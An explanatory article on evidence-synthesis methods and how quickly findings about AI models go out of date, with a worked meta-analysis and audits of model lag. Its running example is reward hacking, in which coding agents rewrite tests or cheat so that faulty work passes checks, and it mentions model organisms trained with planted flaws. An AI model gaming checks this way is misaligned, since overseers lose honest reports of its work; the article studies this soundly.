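# Evidence synthesis in a fast-moving field: scoping, integrative, umbrella and living reviews, and their use in AI alignment research

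## What evidence synthesis is and how the four kinds of review differ

Evidence synthesis is the practice of combining the findings of many studies into one answer using stated, repeatable rules. It draws on primary studies, which report their own data, and usually produces a review. Grant and Booth (2009), in *A typology of reviews*, credit the eighteenth-century physician James Lind with probably the first description of the method. Six years after publishing a trial of treatments for scurvy, Lind surveyed what others had written on the disease and complained that "it was necessary to remove a great deal of rubbish". Explicit methods came only in the twentieth century, largely from medicine. The epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticised doctors for having no regular critical summary of their randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance). Cochrane, the organisation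 named after him, formed in 1992 to supply such summaries, and its handbook is a standard guide to evidence synthesis.

Researchers in other fields have since taken up the methods, and they could be useful in alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend and of testing whether they do. Many alignment experiments use frontier models, the most capable available at a given date. A developer may replace a model before the paper about it appears, whereas a drug stays the same from one trial to the next. These experiments often study reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies the check on a task without doing the work, for instance by rewriting the test that should have caught its faulty program.

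### The steps of a systematic review

Reviewers define the other kinds of review by comparison with the systematic review. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, describe a systematic review as an attempt to gather all the empirical evidence that meets criteria chosen beforehand, to answer one specific question. Ordinary literature reviewers do not have to gather all the evidence, and Grant and Booth warn that they may pick only the work that fits what they already believe. Systematic reviewers could be selective in the same way at almost every step, but each step has a rule that makes this harder.

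Suppose a team wants to know whether a written warning against cheating lowers the rate of reward hacking in AI coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on their own. The team first makes the question precise by naming the population (coding agents), the intervention (the warning), the comparison (the same agents without the warning) and the outcome (the share of tasks on which an agent cheats). Reviewers call this scheme PICO, after the initials. Even at this stage, someone who knows the literature could bias the answer, for example by limiting the question to the kind of warning that worked in the best-known study.

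To guard against this, the team publishes a protocol that sets out the question, the criteria, the search and the planned analysis before it looks at results. Lasserson and colleagues want reviewers to make these choices, as far as possible, in ways that do not depend on what the studies found. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because people who know a subject well enough to review it usually know some of its findings. Partly for this reason, they want the team to include methodologists from outside the subject. Other researchers have argued for leaving subject experts out, but Lasserson and colleagues think a team without them would misjudge how the intervention works in practice. Plans also change for good reasons once work begins, so Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) ask authors to describe any amendment to the protocol. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* is their 27-item checklist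 for reporting systematic reviews.

The team then searches for studies. If it looked only in well-known English-language journals, it would tend to miss disappointing results, which are less likely to be published there. Cochrane requires reviewers to search without limits on language or publication status. Under PRISMA, they should also report the full search strategy for every database and the date they last ran it. Others can then repeat the search and see how up to date the review is, since the last search may have been run long before publication.

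Eligibility criteria are the conditions that a study must meet to enter the review. In Cochrane's *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022), a set of training slides, planning the criteria is the second of ten steps and applying them is the fifth, after the search. Reviewers plan the criteria first because criteria written after seeing the studies can fit the studies they like. Applying the criteria is called screening, and it usually means reading titles and abstracts first and full papers later. Screening excludes most records. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) reprints the abstract of a review of psychological treatments for women who experience partner violence. Its reviewers found 8,122 records, judged 21 studies eligible and had data from 15.

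A reviewer who expects the warning to work can easily find a reason to drop a study in which it failed, because so many studies have to be excluded. To guard against this, two people usually screen the studies independently and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. Page and colleagues consider this slower but probably more reliable than screening by one person, and they cite a randomised trial in which single reviewers missed 13 percent of the relevant studies. Authors should also list the excluded studies that seem to qualify and explain why they left them out. This takes little effort and shows a sceptical reader where to start checking.

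Data extraction, the copying of results out of each paper, involves a lot of choice. A paper on the warning might test three models on two sets of tasks and score cheating in two ways. That gives twelve results, and an extractor could record only the best one. A team can guard against this by extracting every result, or by ranking the possible measures in the protocol and extracting the highest-ranked one that each paper contains. Again, two people extract the results separately and compare them.

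The team then appraises the quality of each study. Page and colleagues prefer the narrower term "risk of bias", the chance that flaws in design, conduct or analysis have pushed a result systematically away from the truth. Medical trials with poor randomisation, heavy loss of participants or assessors who know which treatment a patient received tend to show larger effects. To prevent a biased reviewer from being strict with unwelcome studies and lenient with the rest, two reviewers apply the same published tool to every study. They report a judgement for each type of flaw because a single total score hides the reasons. The process still involves opinion, and Graf, Kranz and colleagues (2021), in *Formen der Evidenzsynthese*, a German overview of review types for urologists, note that even the best-established tools have critics who find their results inconsistent.

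Synthesis is the step at which the team combines the remaining evidence, in words or in numbers. If a team tests enough subgroups of agents, one will show a large effect by chance, so the protocol should name the few subgroups the team intends to examine. The report should give results for all the main outcomes, whether or not they are statistically significant, declare competing interests and state whether the data and code are public. Page and colleagues add that PRISMA is a guide to reporting and should not be used to grade how well a team did the review, since a clear report can describe a poor search.

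### Meta-analysis, worked through

If the studies measure the same thing in comparable ways, the team can run a meta-analysis, a statistical average of their results that gives more weight to more precise studies. This step of a systematic review is optional, and it cannot correct mistakes made in earlier steps. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, opens with the heading "Do not start here!"

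Suppose three studies of the warning report effects of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on a common scale, where zero means that the warning made no difference and higher numbers mean less cheating. Their standard errors are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance if researchers repeated the study, so a small one means a precise study. The usual formula weights each study by one over its squared standard error:

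pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × Yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here Yᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error. The weights are 11.1, 44.4 and 100. The weighted effects add up to 30, and dividing by the total weight of 155.6 gives a pooled effect of about 0.19. The plain average is 0.33. The two differ so much because the largest effect came from the least precise study, which has only 7 percent of the weight. The standard error of the pooled effect is one over the square root of the total weight, or 0.08. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is therefore roughly 0.04 to 0.35.

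This calculation is a fixed-effect meta-analysis, and its confidence interval normally rests on the assumption that all three studies estimate the same true effect. That is hard to believe here, since the studies would have used different agents, tasks and wordings of the warning. Heterogeneity is the statistical term for real differences between study results, beyond what chance explains. A common measure of it is I², the percentage of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences rather than chance. For these three studies, I² is about 38 percent. Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide in which heterogeneity of 0 to 40 percent might not be important and 30 to 60 percent may be moderate, so 38 percent falls in both ranges. They warn against simple thresholds, and with only three studies the figure is very uncertain in any case.

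A random-effects meta-analysis drops the assumption of one true effect. It treats each study as having its own true effect, drawn from a bell curve of possible effects, and estimates the variance of that curve, which statisticians write as τ² (tau squared). The weight of a study, as Cochrane workshop slides set it out, becomes one over the sum of its own variance and τ². By the simplest method of estimation, τ² is about 0.016 here, and the weights move closer together:

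| Study | Effect | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 11.1 (7%) | 9.5 (13%) |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 44.4 (29%) | 26.2 (35%) |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100.0 (64%) | 39.0 (52%) |
| Pooled effect | | | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The new average is higher because study A, which is small and found a large effect, counts for more. The average's confidence interval is also wider, from about 0.01 to 0.46. That interval describes only the uncertainty in the average, but Deeks and colleagues say readers often mistake it for the spread of effects across studies. With many studies, the average can be estimated very precisely even when the effects differ greatly.

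The spread is measured by the prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next study, or the next model, is expected to fall. The formula is M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²), where M is the random-effects average, SE(M) is its standard error (0.12 here) and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies falls. For three studies t is 4.30, and the interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.0. So the average effect appears to be just above zero, yet the next study could easily find that the warning does harm. A developer choosing whether to put the warning into a new model would care more about that possible harm than about the average. Deeks and colleagues encourage using the interval with about five studies or more, because with fewer it can be misleadingly wide or narrow. It also covers only new studies that resemble the old ones, and a study of a new frontier model may not.

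Sometimes the right decision is not to pool results. Critics have long accused meta-analysts of combining studies that are too different to compare. Grant and Booth reply that this is an objection to misuse of the method, which seems fair, but the method is easy to misuse. Deeks and colleagues point out that when studies differ a great deal, a fixed-effect average may describe an effect that exists in no population.

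The example so far assumes that no other studies exist, but some may have gone unpublished. Publication bias is the distortion that arises because striking results are published more often than null results. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The results of Studies A and B are both exactly two standard errors from zero, so they are barely significant. A study as imprecise as A cannot reach significance with an effect smaller than about 0.59. If the true effect were only 0.10, about one such study in twenty would reach significance by luck, and if journals published only significant results, readers would see that study and not the other nineteen. The random-effects method would increase the distortion because it gives small studies extra weight.

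The best-known way to look for missing studies is the funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect against its precision, which should look roughly symmetrical if nothing is missing. Graf and colleagues put the minimum at about ten studies for a funnel plot and usually twenty for Egger's test, a statistical check for asymmetry. They conclude that neither method can be used to assess small reviews. A newer tool, *ROB-ME*, guides reviewers through a structured judgement of how far missing studies, or missing results within studies, could bias a particular meta-analysis. It helps them state the risk but cannot recover the missing results.

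### Four kinds of review

The systematic review is one of many related types of review, and their names are confusing, so it is better to judge a review by what the reviewers did than by its title. Grant and Booth sorted 14 types by how reviewers search, appraise, synthesise and analyse. A later typology has 48 types in seven families, according to St. Catherine University's library guide, *Types of Evidence Synthesis and Literature Reviews*. Grant and Booth found that few types had explicit methods and that many overlapped. Of the 17 library science reviews in their table, twelve were labelled "systematic review", but the table records no appraisal of study quality for five of those twelve.

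Four kinds of review matter most for a field that moves quickly. A scoping review maps what a literature covers without judging which findings are true. An integrative review combines different kinds of evidence, such as experiments, cases and theory, on one question. An umbrella review synthesizes other reviews. A living review is kept up to date by its authors under a published schedule or rule.

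| Kind | Question | Unit | Appraises quality? | Output | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping review | What has the literature covered, and where are the gaps? | Any study or document on the topic | Usually not | A map, mostly in tables | Stays accurate up to its search date, but lacks everything newer |
| Integrative review | What follows from different kinds of evidence on one question? | Experiments, cases and theoretical work | Yes, though each kind of evidence may need its own checklist | An argued account, often with a framework | Experimental findings date first; the framework may last longer |
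| Umbrella review | What have earlier reviewers concluded, and do they agree? | Reviews and meta-analyses | Yes: the reviews, the studies inside them, or both | A side-by-side comparison of reviews | Already behind when it appears, because the reviews lag behind the studies |
| Living review | What does the evidence support as of the latest update? | Usually primary studies | Yes, for each new study | A dated version of a continuing review | Stays current while the team keeps to its schedule, then ages like any other |

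Grant and Booth's 14 types of review include scoping and umbrella reviews but not integrative or living reviews. Their nearest equivalent to the integrative review is the mixed studies review, and living reviews came later. Graf and colleagues see little difference in method between a living review and an ordinary systematic review, apart from the updating. The four kinds can therefore overlap, since a team could turn a scoping or umbrella review into a living review by keeping it up to date.

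The column on quality matters most in practice. Scoping reviewers do not usually appraise the studies they include, so Grant and Booth hold that nobody should base policy or practice on a scoping review's findings. For example, twenty weak studies of a warning against cheating would fill a large area of the map and still give a developer no good reason to use the warning. Umbrella reviews have a different weakness, because umbrella reviewers do not search for primary studies. If every earlier reviewer missed the same unfavourable experiment, it will be missing from the umbrella review too.

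## How quickly findings about AI systems go out of date

Even a careful review goes out of date, because researchers keep running studies after the reviewers finish their search. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, measured how long this takes in medicine. They checked 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures from 1995 to 2005 for later evidence that would have justified an update. The reviews were of high quality and included a median of 13 trials and 2,663 participants.

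### The medical baseline

The team first defined "out of date" in a supplement, *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*. To check for numerical signals, the researchers added the new trials to each original meta-analysis and looked at its primary outcomes and any figures on deaths. A review needed updating if one of these results gained or lost statistical significance, or if an effect changed by at least half. For example, if a review found that a drug cut the risk of death by 30 percent and the new trials lowered that figure to 10 percent, the effect would be a third of its former size and the review would count as out of date. The team ignored changes in significance when both results were close to the threshold.

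Other signals came from the wording of conclusions. Shojania and colleagues placed each review's conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective", then did the same for newer meta-analyses, treatment guidelines, textbooks and pivotal trials. They counted a trial as pivotal if it was at least three times as large as any earlier one or appeared in one of five leading journals. They called a move of one point a major change. A move of two points meant that doctors should stop acting on the review until it was updated. New evidence of serious harm, or of a clearly better treatment, could have the same effect.

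Of the 100 reviews, 57 showed at least one signal. The median time to a first signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), but 23 percent of reviews had one within two years of publication, 15 percent had one within a year, and 7 percent were already out of date when published. Within a year of the end of the search, only 4 percent had a signal. Much of the early ageing therefore happened between the search and publication.

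Reviews whose original studies disagreed needed updating at about twice the rate of the others. This suggests that reviews of AI research may need frequent updating, because studies of the same question usually differ in model, prompt and task. Shojania and colleagues judged whether reviews needed updating without subject experts, who might have dismissed some signals or noticed others.

The comparison with AI is limited because a finding about an AI system can go unchallenged and still be of little use once the developer has replaced the system. Researchers who audit AI papers have therefore measured how old or how weak the tested models were. They did not rerun the experiments, so they cannot give a survival time to compare with the 5.5 years.

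### How far behind the tested models are

The largest of these audits covers several fields. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidate records and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. A language model screened the records and extracted most of the data from titles and abstracts, and two people checked a sample of its work.

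The researchers compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart, differ by 7.9 points.

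The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so researchers were moving to better models roughly two-thirds as fast as developers released them. At the frontier's rate, 10.45 points is about ten months of progress.

The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about dates. Of the 4,757 full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could read for this purpose, only 18.4 percent stated when the authors ran their tests. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Changing that assumption changes the result a great deal:

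| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Among the 746 papers that stated their test dates and whose models had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. One likely reason is that 180 days is too short an estimate of the delay between testing and publication. If a team tests the best available model in June 2024 and publishes in June 2025, the rule dates the test to December 2024 and compares the team's model with the best one on sale that month. Six months of progress by developers is then counted as the team's own lag. The median of 3.52 is close to the 3.83 in the last row, which suggests that the typical delay is nearer a year.

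The papers that state their dates are also not a representative sample. About 28 percent of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5 percent of coding papers. The full texts the two researchers could obtain came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap for 2024 papers was 2.21 points. The published figures do not show how much of the drop comes from better dates and how much from a different mix of papers.

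The first row of the table is the most relevant for judging how current a paper is. It assumes no delay, so it approximates the gap on the day of publication, and that gap of 14.84 points is more than a year of progress.

The estimate also depends on a second guess, about which model a paper tested. Many abstracts say only "ChatGPT", a product in which OpenAI has changed the underlying model several times. Gringras and Salahshoor treated these mentions as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model. In 189 such papers the full text named the model, and the true gap was smaller than the rule implied in 119 of them and larger in none. If every bare mention of ChatGPT meant the best model the product offered at the time, the median gap would fall to 2.21 points. That figure is surely too low, since the best model was often not the free one. Leaving out every paper with a bare mention gives a median of 7.49.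 The direction of the result is therefore far more secure than its size, and 10.45 is probably too high for the gap at the time of testing.

None of this shows that the old findings are wrong, since a newer model may fail in the same way as the older one. If outdated models had made AI look worse than it is, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this and found no sign of it. The difference was −0.29 points, with a confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The check is weak because it compares different papers on different tasks, but it is a reason not to dismiss a discouraging result just because the model was old.

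The more serious problem is how authors word their conclusions. After correcting for errors in the automated reading, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by 23 percent with each year of publication. A claim like "AI misses half of diagnoses" can become false with the next release, while "GPT-4o mini, without tools, missed half the diagnoses" stays true. Most reviewers first screen studies by abstract, so they will often see only the general claim.

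Researchers also say little about elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings they use to draw out what a model can do. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Of the full texts about such models, 21.2 percent reported whether that mode was on. Without these details, a reviewer who finds two conflicting results cannot tell whether the models changed or the settings did.

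### Age in days, and in medicine

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, used days instead of capability points to measure how old the models in papers were. Iacono hand-picked 40 papers from July 2025 to July 2026 to cover a wide range of tasks and publication types. Age is the time from the release of the newest model in a paper to the paper's appearance. The median was 281 days, about nine months, and the range was 11 to 939 days.

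The median model age was 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints, which authors post online before peer review. Gringras and Salahshoor found the same pattern in capability points, with medians of 12.63 for journals and 2.91 for preprints. But a recent preprint may not include a recent model. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

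In 35 of the 40 papers, at least one tested model family already had a public successor when the paper appeared. Only seven papers identified a model precisely, for example by a dated version. Three clearly reran some of their tests on a successor. These counts do not give rates for the field, because Iacono did not use a fixed search, coded all the papers alone and produced the paper in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The coding is public, so anyone can check it line by line, which is harder with 18,574 records.

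In medicine the lag seems to be longer. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. About half named a model whose release could be dated. Among these, the mean time from the release of the newest named model to publication rose from about four months at the start of the period to about eighteen at the end.

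Some of that rise was inevitable, because a model that gets no further releases gets older each year. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023. By switching to newer models, researchers avoided about 56 percent of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

Randomised trials, usually the most trusted design, tested models a median of 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. About 62 percent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Half of the trials did not report which version they used. Reviews lagged by 3.5 quarters, although only 27 percent of them named a model in the title or abstract.

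Randomised trials probably lag both because of the models that trial teams choose and because trials take a long time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag to the choice of model and not to the length of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But a team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was current, and published in 2025 counts as having chosen a discontinued model, even though the model became outdated because the trial was slow. For families still in development, the audit dates a model by the family's latest release before publication, whichever version the team used, and this hides most of any delay. The comparison also rests on only 22 trials.

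### Which claims age fastest

Claims in the same paper can age at very different speeds. Iacono separates model age from claim currency, which is how far a conclusion still holds after the systems it came from have changed. Reviewers would then update individual claims, and might keep one finding from a paper while setting another aside. Iacono proposes four classes, and the last column below adds an alignment finding for each.

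| Class of claim | How quickly it ages | What authors should do | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the test setup | Date the claim, list newer models at acceptance, retest some cases if the answer may change | Which of five models cheats least on coding tasks |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | Fast, when the product, access route or policy changes | Report the full configuration and say what change would call for a retest | How often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests |
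| Error patterns and mechanisms | Varies; the pattern may outlast the score | Retest typical failures and say which mechanism should carry over | Why a warning against cheating lowers the rate |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slow, but tied to the model | Record the model and ask whether the effect depends on its abilities | How often programmers notice that an agent has cheated |

Rankings are the clearest example of findings that go out of date quickly. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent and GPT-5 74.9 percent. The test setups differed, so the difference is not entirely due to the models. Even so, a 2024 claim that language models could not fix most of these faults would have been out of date within about a year.

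Most headline numbers in alignment research belong to the two fast classes because they are rates of bad behaviour in particular models. In the earlier example of a warning against reward hacking, the finding that "the agent cheated on 12 percent of tasks" applies to one version of one agent and gives a developer little basis for predicting how the next will behave. The finding that "the warning halved the rate of cheating" may last longer, but a more capable agent could find ways to cheat that the warning does not mention. An explanation is most likely to last, for instance that the agent cheats when it cannot tell which shortcuts its users allow, but even that needs testing on several models from different dates before anyone relies on it.

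The same applies to model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a flaw so that they can study it. The important question is whether a method that detects or removes the planted flaw also works on flaws that arise by themselves in stronger models. The rate at which a model organism shows its flaw is of little interest, since the researchers put it there. A claim that a method carries over to stronger models is about a mechanism, and its age in days is a poor guide to how well it holds.

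Alignment researchers who study deployed behaviour can also measure the wrong model. Iacono notes that, according to Anthropic, requests that triggered the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model could go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. People who study refusals send this sort of request, so they could publish a refusal rate under the wrong model's name, and a new date on the paper would not correct the mistake.

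Even findings about people, which ought to last longest, can go out of date quickly. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced open-source programmers to list their own tasks and randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). In a repeat that began in August 2025 (METR, 2026), ten programmers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include no effect.

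METR treats the new figures as very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up is larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those in the study said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others from taking part. Within about a year, the finding that AI slows experienced programmers had become a much less useful guide to current tools, and the experiment had become harder to repeat.

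One case does not refute Iacono, who says that effects on people depend partly on the model, but it suggests sorting those effects by how directly they depend on the tool's quality. The time a task takes depends on it directly, so it can change as fast as a ranking. How far people trust a confident answer may change more slowly. In alignment, studies of human oversight are closer to the programming experiment, because whether a person catches an AI system's mistake depends on how subtle the mistakes have become.

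No one has run a comparable audit of alignment papers, so it is uncertain how well these figures apply to them. Alignment researchers publish many preprints, which would make the models they study newer than average. Experiments that need a model's weights are a likely exception, because the developers of the most capable models rarely release the weights.

Iacono's classes are a proposal. No one has tested whether two reviewers would sort the same claims the same way, and the scheme gives no expiry dates.

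### Reporting enough to date a finding

A reviewer can judge the currency of a claim only if the authors recorded what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for this, called VERSIO-AI, in four blocks:

- The model: its exact version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of testing.
- The context: why the authors chose this model over others in the same family, whether they claim to describe the frontier, a deployed product or one tier of model, and what they compared it with.
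- The settings: whether reasoning was on and how much of it the model could use, along with the tools, the surrounding software and the prompts.
- The conclusion: the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the stated conclusion matches the evidence.

They would like journals to reject papers without review unless the papers state at least the exact version, the scope of the claim and the reasoning mode. They estimate that this takes about two sentences.

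The two researchers leave the test date out of that minimum, which is strange given how much of their own audit rests on a guess about dates. Under a separate specification for the checklist, a paper fails if it lacks the model version or the test date, and the researchers say they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The second rule is better for evidence synthesis because a reviewer can often guess the scope of a claim from the text, but cannot recover the date of an experiment if the paper omits it.

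Authors tend to report what is easy to report. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9 percent gave the model version but only 50.9 percent gave the date of the queries and 49.1 percent the exact prompt. A completed checklist would also not show whether a team had used the model well, because the team could describe a poor prompt in complete detail and still pass. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but say that a separate study would have to test whether any improvement came from the checklist.

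Iacono proposes that when a journal accepts a paper, its authors add a dated note listing relevant new models and the conclusions they might affect. For important claims likely to change, they would also rerun a small set of cases, chosen in advance, on a successor model and publish the result as a dated supplement, leaving the original analysis unchanged. The set would include borderline and safety-critical cases because those are the most likely to alter the conclusion. This would take far fewer resources than repeating a whole study and would give reviewers two dated results where they now usually have one. It is not yet known whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

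## Scoping reviews: mapping what a literature says

Scoping reviewers establish which findings exist by searching widely, then sorting and counting what they find. This has to happen before anyone can judge which findings still hold. The method suits a young field whose vocabulary is unsettled, but readers can easily mistake the number of papers on a problem for the strength of the evidence about it.

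### How reviewers map a literature

Two social policy researchers, Arksey and O'Malley (2005), set out the standard framework in *Scoping Studies*. They based it on their own review of services for people who look after someone with a mental health problem. The framework has five stages and an optional sixth.

Arksey and O'Malley began by asking broadly what the literature contained on whether services for carers worked and were worth their cost. Even "services for carers" was ambiguous, since day care for the patient may also help the carer. They advise reviewers to start with a wide definition and narrow it once they know how much literature there is. A team mapping research on reward hacking would likewise start by asking what anyone has tried against cheating, on which systems, and how they measured the result, whereas a systematic reviewer might ask whether a written warning lowers the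 rate of cheating.

The two researchers searched 16 databases, checked reference lists, went through key journals by hand and contacted organisations in the field. They collected 3,867 references. Two databases returned more than 1,500 each and four returned fewer than ten, so a team that chose its databases badly could have concluded that almost nothing had been written on the subject.

The third stage is selection. Two reviewers applied the same criteria to every reference, but they wrote the criteria after becoming familiar with the literature. This would be a serious fault in a systematic review. It does less harm when a review doesn't estimate an effect, though a team can still choose criteria that favor the studies it finds interesting. The reviewers obtained the full text of nearly 500 articles and kept 204.

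They then charted the studies by recording the same items about each one on a form: authors, year, place, type of service, people studied, aims, methods, outcome measures and main results. Many reports lacked some of this information, so the chart had blanks.

In the last of the five stages, Arksey and O'Malley counted the studies by place, method and type of service and described them under 11 headings, using the same template for each. They did not weigh the evidence for any service. They argue that a scoping reviewer who has not assessed quality cannot tell whether a study's findings are robust. The map can also miss gaps where the only studies are poor.

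The optional stage is consultation. Arksey and O'Malley asked carers, practitioners and national organisations what the literature had missed. Researchers had mostly measured the carer's stress, burden or knowledge, while the people consulted also cared about benefits to the patient, the family and society. A team mapping alignment research could similarly ask engineers which failures they see in the agents they deploy.

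Three full-time staff spent six months on the York scoping review, and a specialist ran the searches. Six months is a modest delay in medicine, but AI developers can replace several of the models under study in that time.

Levac, Colquhoun and O'Brien later refined the framework in *Scoping studies*, drawing on three scoping studies of their own. Among other changes, they asked reviewers to tie the question to a stated purpose. JBI, an organisation that publishes guidance on evidence synthesis, built its own method on both versions, as it explains in *The scoping review framework*.

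Reporting has a separate standard, PRISMA-ScR, which Tricco, Lillie and colleagues published in 2018 as an extension of the PRISMA checklist. *Scoping reviews*, a 2021 methods paper, stresses that PRISMA-ScR is not a guide to doing the review. Authors can follow any of the three methods and use the checklist to report what they did. Its items, reprinted in the published review *Mental Health of the Roma Population in Spain*, include explaining why the question suits a scoping review, stating whether a protocol exists, listing every source searched and giving the date of the most recent search.

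A team mapping AI research would also need to chart each study's model version and test date, because the search date does not show how old the tested models were.

### Hagendorff's map of generative AI ethics

*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) is among the best-documented scoping reviews in AI. Hagendorff wanted to list every ethical issue raised in the literature on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code, sound or video.

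Hagendorff ran 29 keyword combinations through Google Scholar, the preprint server arXiv and the philosophy database PhilPapers, and gave five written prompts to Elicit, an AI-based search engine for papers. Hagendorff took the first 25 results from each search, or the first 50 from Elicit. This gave 1,674 results, or 1,120 after removing duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts left 162 papers. Reference lists and later monitoring added 17 more, for a total of 179.

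Hagendorff read these paragraph by paragraph and labelled each argument about harms, benefits, values or policy, creating a new label for each new issue. He then merged similar labels in a second round, which resulted in 378 issues in 19 topics. The method follows PRISMA, but Hagendorff is the only author, and the methods section mentions no second reader who screened or labelled papers independently. He acknowledges that the topics are partly subjective and that some overlap.

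Most of the searches took place on 30 October 2023 and the PhilPapers search on 21 December. Monitoring for new papers stopped on 22 January 2024. The preprint followed in February and the journal article on 17 September, almost eleven months after the main search. While monitoring new papers and checking reference lists, Hagendorff accepted only reviews, overviews and taxonomies. The 179 documents could therefore include a January 2024 survey that repeated older claims, but not a new experiment from that month.

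### What the ranking measures

Fairness is first "by far" in Hagendorff's ranking, followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy. Alignment is ninth. Hagendorff reports that some principles counted in earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines, such as accountability, had since become less prominent.

These figures count mentions, and one article can contribute several, as Hagendorff added in the journal version. The preprint's chart describes them only as prevalence in the literature. They therefore don't show how many papers discuss each topic, or how serious the problems are. Counting papers could give a very different ranking. If one long report raises fairness in thirty paragraphs and nine short papers each raise privacy twice, fairness gets thirty mentions to privacy's eighteen, although nine times as many papers discuss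 privacy. Hagendorff's results cite documents of very different lengths, including one of three pages and another of 212.

The review's results depend on its keywords as much as on its counting. Of the 29 keyword combinations, 24 pair "ethic*" or "risk*" with one of twelve terms for generative AI, and the other five concern safety or alignment. None contains a word such as "benefit". Hagendorff found that the literature focuses on harms, and in the preprint he attributed this to human psychology and the nature of duty-based ethics. The journal version adds another explanation and lists it first, that the keywords may have produced the imbalance.

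The same doubt applies to Hagendorff's criticism that the literature concentrates on language models and image generators and neglects agents, though the article does not qualify this finding in the same way. Six of the twelve search terms for generative AI concern image generation, including the product names Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, and none mentions agents. Such a search would find many papers about images and few about agents even if researchers had written equal numbers of both.

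The cut-off at 25 results strengthens the effect because it gives every search the same maximum, even though "ethic*" with "ChatGPT" must have matched far more papers on Google Scholar than "risk*" with "Midjourney". Google Scholar also ranks results partly by citations, so the first 25 will tend to be papers that others already cite. Hagendorff accepts that the review may have missed relevant papers lower down the lists. The York reviewers, by contrast, went through all 3,867 references.

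The ranking also depends on how topics are divided. Hagendorff treats safety and alignment as separate topics and places reward hacking under alignment, but acknowledges that the two overlap. Splitting one subject in two lowers the rank of each part, so alignment's ninth place is weak evidence that ethicists paid little attention to it.

The list of issues is more reliable than their ranking. An issue needs to appear in only one paper to be among the 378, so a reader can use the list to check whether a plan for testing a model has overlooked something. The ranking, however, depends on keywords, cut-offs, paper length and topic boundaries.

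### Searching a divided field

A reviewer's keywords matter more when researchers use different words for related problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes such a split between safety researchers, who worry about loss of control, deceptive models and catastrophe, and ethics researchers, who work on bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use.

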